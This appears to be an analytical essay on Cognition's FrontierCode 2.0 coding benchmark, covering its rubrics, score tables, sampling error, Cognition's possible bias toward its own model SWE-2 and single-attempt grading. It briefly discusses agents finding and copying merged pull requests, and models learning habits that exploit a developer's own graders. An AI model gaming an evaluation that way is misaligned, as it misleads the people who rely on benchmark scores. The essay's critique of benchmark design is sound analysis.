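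Suppose the duration library can also read a time limit from a settings file, using its own copy of the code that splits the text. The issue mentions only `parse_duration`. The rubric could have two tests:

```python
def test_reported_bug():
    assert parse_duration("1h 30m") == 5400

def test_same_bug_in_settings():
    assert load_timeout('timeout = "1h 30m"') == 5400
```

A patch that changes only `parse_duration` passes the first test and fails the second.

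This differs from the sympy task that OpenAI faulted for testing two issues its prompt left out. An agent could not have guessed those issues, but it would find the second copy if it searched the duration library for other code that splits durations.

Even so, maintainers may disagree about such a criterion. Some would want both fixes in one pull request, while others would ask for the second fix separately. A thoroughness criterion can also conflict with a scope check. If the rubric requires the settings code to work but allows changes only to the parser and its tests, a direct fix to the settings code will fail the scope check. Grading the reference solution would normally expose the contradiction.

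Cognition contrasts its deliberately incomplete prompts with one from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. The agent must write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The prompt lists the features that the agent can leave out, describes the hidden tests and requires the new code to be at least 5,000 times faster than the old, so the agent knows almost exactly how it will be graded.

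### A standard that the project never applied

In FrontierCode 2.0, 80% of the reference solutions differ from the merged patch, up from 60% in the first version. These solutions reflect the task author's judgement, with hindsight, of what the project should accept, whereas SWE-bench relies on the patch the project actually merged, which anyone can look up.

That judgement is probably better than the original review, especially where the merged code had a bug that nobody noticed. It may also be stricter than the standard applied to the project's human contributors. A merged patch could fail the rubric for its own task, much as METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the patches their projects had merged.

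Grading the merged patches with the rubrics would show how much stricter the standard is, at least for tasks that come from a single pull request. Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% on version 2.0 would be about half the human level if those patches averaged 90%, and about three-quarters if they averaged 60%. Lu and colleagues gave no such baseline for the first version, so its scores don't show how models compare with human contributors.

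As a side effect, the altered solutions give some protection against copying. An agent that finds the merged pull request and copies it undetected may still fail, because the rubric may require something the merged code lacks. The protection is weak where the altered solution differs only slightly from the merged one, and a capable agent could start from the published patch and improve it.

### Scores on both versions

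Cognition published scores for eight models on both versions, each at its best reasoning effort. The 1.1 scores are for Main.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
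| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The comparison leaves out Claude Fable 5.1, which had scored 50.9% on version 1.1.

The gap between the best and worst of the eight models grew from 11 points to 28, mainly because the top two lost about ten points each and the others lost around twenty or more. Extra blockers alone would have lowered every score. If the scores are treated as pass rates and each blocker as an independent hurdle, 43% more blockers would turn a pass rate of *p* into *p*^1.43. This predicts 42% for Opus 5.5 and 41% for GPT-6 Astra, slightly below their actual scores. For the other six it predicts 31% to 37%, 6 to 13 points too high. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that the larger changes or the thoroughness criteria were a particular problem for the weaker models.

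It is less clear whether version 2.0 measures how well a model infers what the user left unsaid, as Cognition intends. The SWE-2 announcement also gives Terminal-Bench 4 scores for three of the eight models, and the pattern is much the same. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%, SWE-2 27.3% and Kimi K3 21.5%. If Terminal-Bench's detailed prompts separate the models in the same way as FrontierCode's short ones, both benchmarks may mostly reflect how well models handle hard tasks. Three models are too few to settle this. Rerunning the FrontierCode tasks with the thoroughness requirements written into the prompts would be a better test. SWE-bench Pro made a similar comparison by testing GPT-5 with and without its list of requirements.

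### Cognition's own model

Cognition selects the tasks, approves the rubrics, decides which internet use is unfair and publishes the ranking. The ranking also includes Cognition's own model, SWE-2, which it sells as part of Devin. Cognition made SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward for successful attempts.

SWE-2 fell from third place on version 1.1 to sixth on 2.0. One could take this as a sign that Cognition had tuned the model to its own benchmark, and that the new tasks exposed it. But Kimi K3, which Cognition did not train, lost just as many points. If the extra training had mainly taught SWE-2 to do well on version 1.1, its lead over Kimi K3 should have shrunk on the new tasks, and it grew slightly. Cognition also reported similar gains on benchmarks that other organisations built:

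| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% | 5.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 17.7% | 23.9% | 6.2 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 5.8 |

This is fairly good evidence against narrow tuning to version 1.1, but it doesn't rule out a subtler advantage. Cognition built both versions of FrontierCode with much the same methods, and it also builds the graders it uses in training. For SWE-2, it used earlier versions of the model to find and fix weaknesses in those graders. A model that learns from Cognition's graders might pick up habits that score well on Cognition's rubrics, and so gain on both versions. The similar gains on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench make a large advantage of this kind unlikely, although those scores come from Cognition too.

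Cognition published a table in which its own model ranked lower than before, which is some evidence of impartiality, but not proof. Cognition had made SWE-2's score on version 1.1 the headline of its launch seven weeks earlier, so readers would have noticed if the model had been missing. A biased benchmark could also rank a model sixth when it deserved to be eighth. To rule out bias, an outside organisation would have to run the models itself, with access to the rubrics and the records of the runs.

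### Sampling error

Neither Cognition's June scores nor the table comparing versions 1.1 and 2.0 has error bars. A benchmark is a sample of the tasks its designers could have chosen, so a different 50 tasks would have given somewhat different scores. We can estimate how different without seeing the results for each task.

The uncertainty is greatest if a model always gets full marks on some tasks and always gets zero on the rest. Repeating each task five times then adds no information, and the standard error is

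√(p(1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of tasks. For Opus 4.8 on Diamond, this is √(0.134 × 0.866 / 50), or 4.8 percentage points. If all the tasks are instead equally hard for the model, the five attempts count as separate trials and the error falls by a factor of √5, to 2.2 points. Partial marks reduce both figures a little. The table applies the same calculation to version 2.0, taking it to have about 132 tasks.

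| Model and benchmark | Score | Standard error if tasks are equally hard | Standard error if each task is always or never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Diamond | 13.4% | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5, Diamond | 6.3% | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, version 2.0 | 45.5% | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| SWE-2, version 2.0 | 23.9% | 1.7 | 3.7 |

Tasks vary a lot in difficulty, so the true values are probably closer to the last column. A 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so Opus 4.8's score of 13.4% on Diamond could be off by as much as nine points either way.

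Comparisons between models are somewhat safer, because all the models attempt the same tasks. If they tend to fail the same ones, part of the error cancels out. Even if none of it did, GPT-6 Astra's 14.2-point lead over Grok 4.7 on version 2.0 would be more than twice the largest plausible standard error of the difference, about 5.8 points, so the gap between the top two models and the rest is very likely real. Opus 5.5's 2.7-point lead over GPT-6 Astra could easily be due to chance, as could the order from third place to sixth, where 4.7 points separate Grok 4.7 from SWE-2.

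One of the benchmark's contributors has defended the small number of tasks on the grounds that each has 20 to 40 criteria. This helps much less than it seems to, because results on the same task tend to go together. An agent that misunderstands the request will fail many of its criteria at once. If each of *n* tasks has *m* criteria, and results within a task have a correlation of *r*, the criteria are worth about

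nm / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With 50 tasks, 30 criteria per task and a correlation of 0.3, the 1,500 criteria are worth about 155. Adding more criteria to the same tasks could never raise this above 167.

The scoring rule weakens the defence further, because a patch that fails any blocker scores zero whatever other criteria it meets. At a score of 13.4%, most attempts must have failed a blocker. The number of criteria would matter more if Cognition reported the share of all criteria that each model met.

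A better defence applies only to readers who just want to know how the models did on these particular tasks. For them the choice of tasks doesn't matter, and the only uncertainty is the variation between runs, which is at most 2.2 points for Opus 4.8 on Diamond. Most people consult a benchmark to predict how a model will do on their own code, and the choice of tasks is the main source of error in that prediction.

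Tasks from the same project add to that error, because the same maintainer's strictness may affect all of them. Version 2.0 improves on this, since 132 tasks from 56 projects would average between two and three per project, compared with about four in the original benchmark. Cognition could remove most of the guesswork by publishing each model's score on every task, with the tasks numbered instead of named. Anyone could then calculate the errors while the tasks stayed private.

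### The best effort level

A model with more effort settings has more chances of a lucky score, because Cognition reports whichever setting did best. If a model's settings were all equally good, and each score varied by 1.9 points from one set of runs to another, the best score would be too high by about 2.2 points on average with five settings and about 1.1 points with two. The model with five settings would therefore gain only about one point over the other, and less if its settings differed in quality. That could matter when comparing Opus 5.5 with GPT-6 Astra, but not when comparing either of them with Grok 4.7.

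A more serious objection is that the settings differ between developers, and one developer's highest setting may use several times as much computation as another's. In June, Opus 4.8 used up to four times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) as GPT-5.5. A ranking by best score does not account for this difference.

Cognition answers this objection with a second chart, which plots each score against the average cost of an attempt at list prices. On version 2.0, Opus 5.5 is the best choice at the expensive end, and GPT-6.1 Sol does particularly well for its cost. The chart largely resolves the objection for readers who consult it. The ranking is still useful for comparing how good a patch each model can produce if cost is no concern. Scores also depend on the harness. Epoch AI lists Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin among those in use, so each score applies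 to a combination of model, harness and effort level.

### Tasks that outsiders cannot read

Keeping the tasks private prevents developers from training on them, but outsiders then can't check whether the criteria are fair. Lu and colleagues offered to evaluate any developer's model, which makes the ranking more open to competitors. A developer still can't tell whether a low score came from a bad patch or a bad criterion.

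Some companies disclose much less about their private benchmarks. Ganhotra cites an internal OpenAI benchmark on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI's launch announcement reported no results for other companies' models and didn't explain what the benchmark contained or how it had been checked. Cognition, by contrast, tests its competitors' models, has described its methods at length and has published a sample task.

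The secrecy is also incomplete. Cognition can keep the rubrics to itself, but to test a model that runs on its developer's servers, it has to send the prompts there and trust the developer not to train on them. The projects' code is also public. Jain prefers benchmarks built from private code because agents can then use the internet freely without finding the answer. FrontierCode can't easily use private code, because its claim to authority depends on maintainers of well-known public projects.

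Cognition could allow more checking without publishing the current tasks. It could let independent maintainers read a random sample of the rubrics in confidence. It could also release the version 1.1 tasks that it doesn't reuse, since its public leaderboard has moved to 2.0. Ganhotra also wants a second score for any part of a benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. In FrontierCode, that would be the tasks that maintainers wrote as free-form requests and that no public pull request resolves. If a model did much better on the other tasks, it might be remembering or finding published code, though the two groups might also differ in difficulty.

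### One attempt and no review comments

A FrontierCode agent submits one patch and gets no feedback. In an open-source project, a maintainer usually comments on a patch that fails a blocker, and the contributor fixes it. Opus 4.8's patch for the jsonschema project printed only the first line of each long warning through the new function. One sentence from the maintainer would probably have fixed that, but FrontierCode gives the patch zero, the same score as a patch that doesn't compile.

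Suppose two models each pass 45% of tasks on the first attempt. After one round of comments, the first model passes 85% and the second 55%. A maintainer would much rather work with the first, but the benchmark gives both the same score.

The agent can't ask questions either, and this matters more in version 2.0. An agent that notices the duration library's settings file might sensibly ask whether to fix it in the same pull request, and many maintainers would welcome the question. On FrontierCode the agent has to guess, and it fails the whole task if it guesses wrong about a blocker.

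Cognition argues for a single attempt because users increasingly want agents to work without repeated corrections or clarifications. This fairly describes one way to use them. A person who hands over twenty tasks at once doesn't want to answer questions about each, and every round of comments takes up a reviewer's time. Single attempts are also easier to grade consistently. A benchmark with conversation needs somebody to play the maintainer, and if a language model does so, its answers add variation between runs.

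A limited version would avoid most of that difficulty. The maintainer could write one review comment in advance for each blocker, such as "Send the whole warning through one call." If a patch fails, the software would give the agent the comments for the blockers it missed, let it revise the patch once, and grade the revision. Cognition could report this score alongside the present one. The comments would have to describe the problem without giving away the solution, as maintainers already do when they want contributors to learn.
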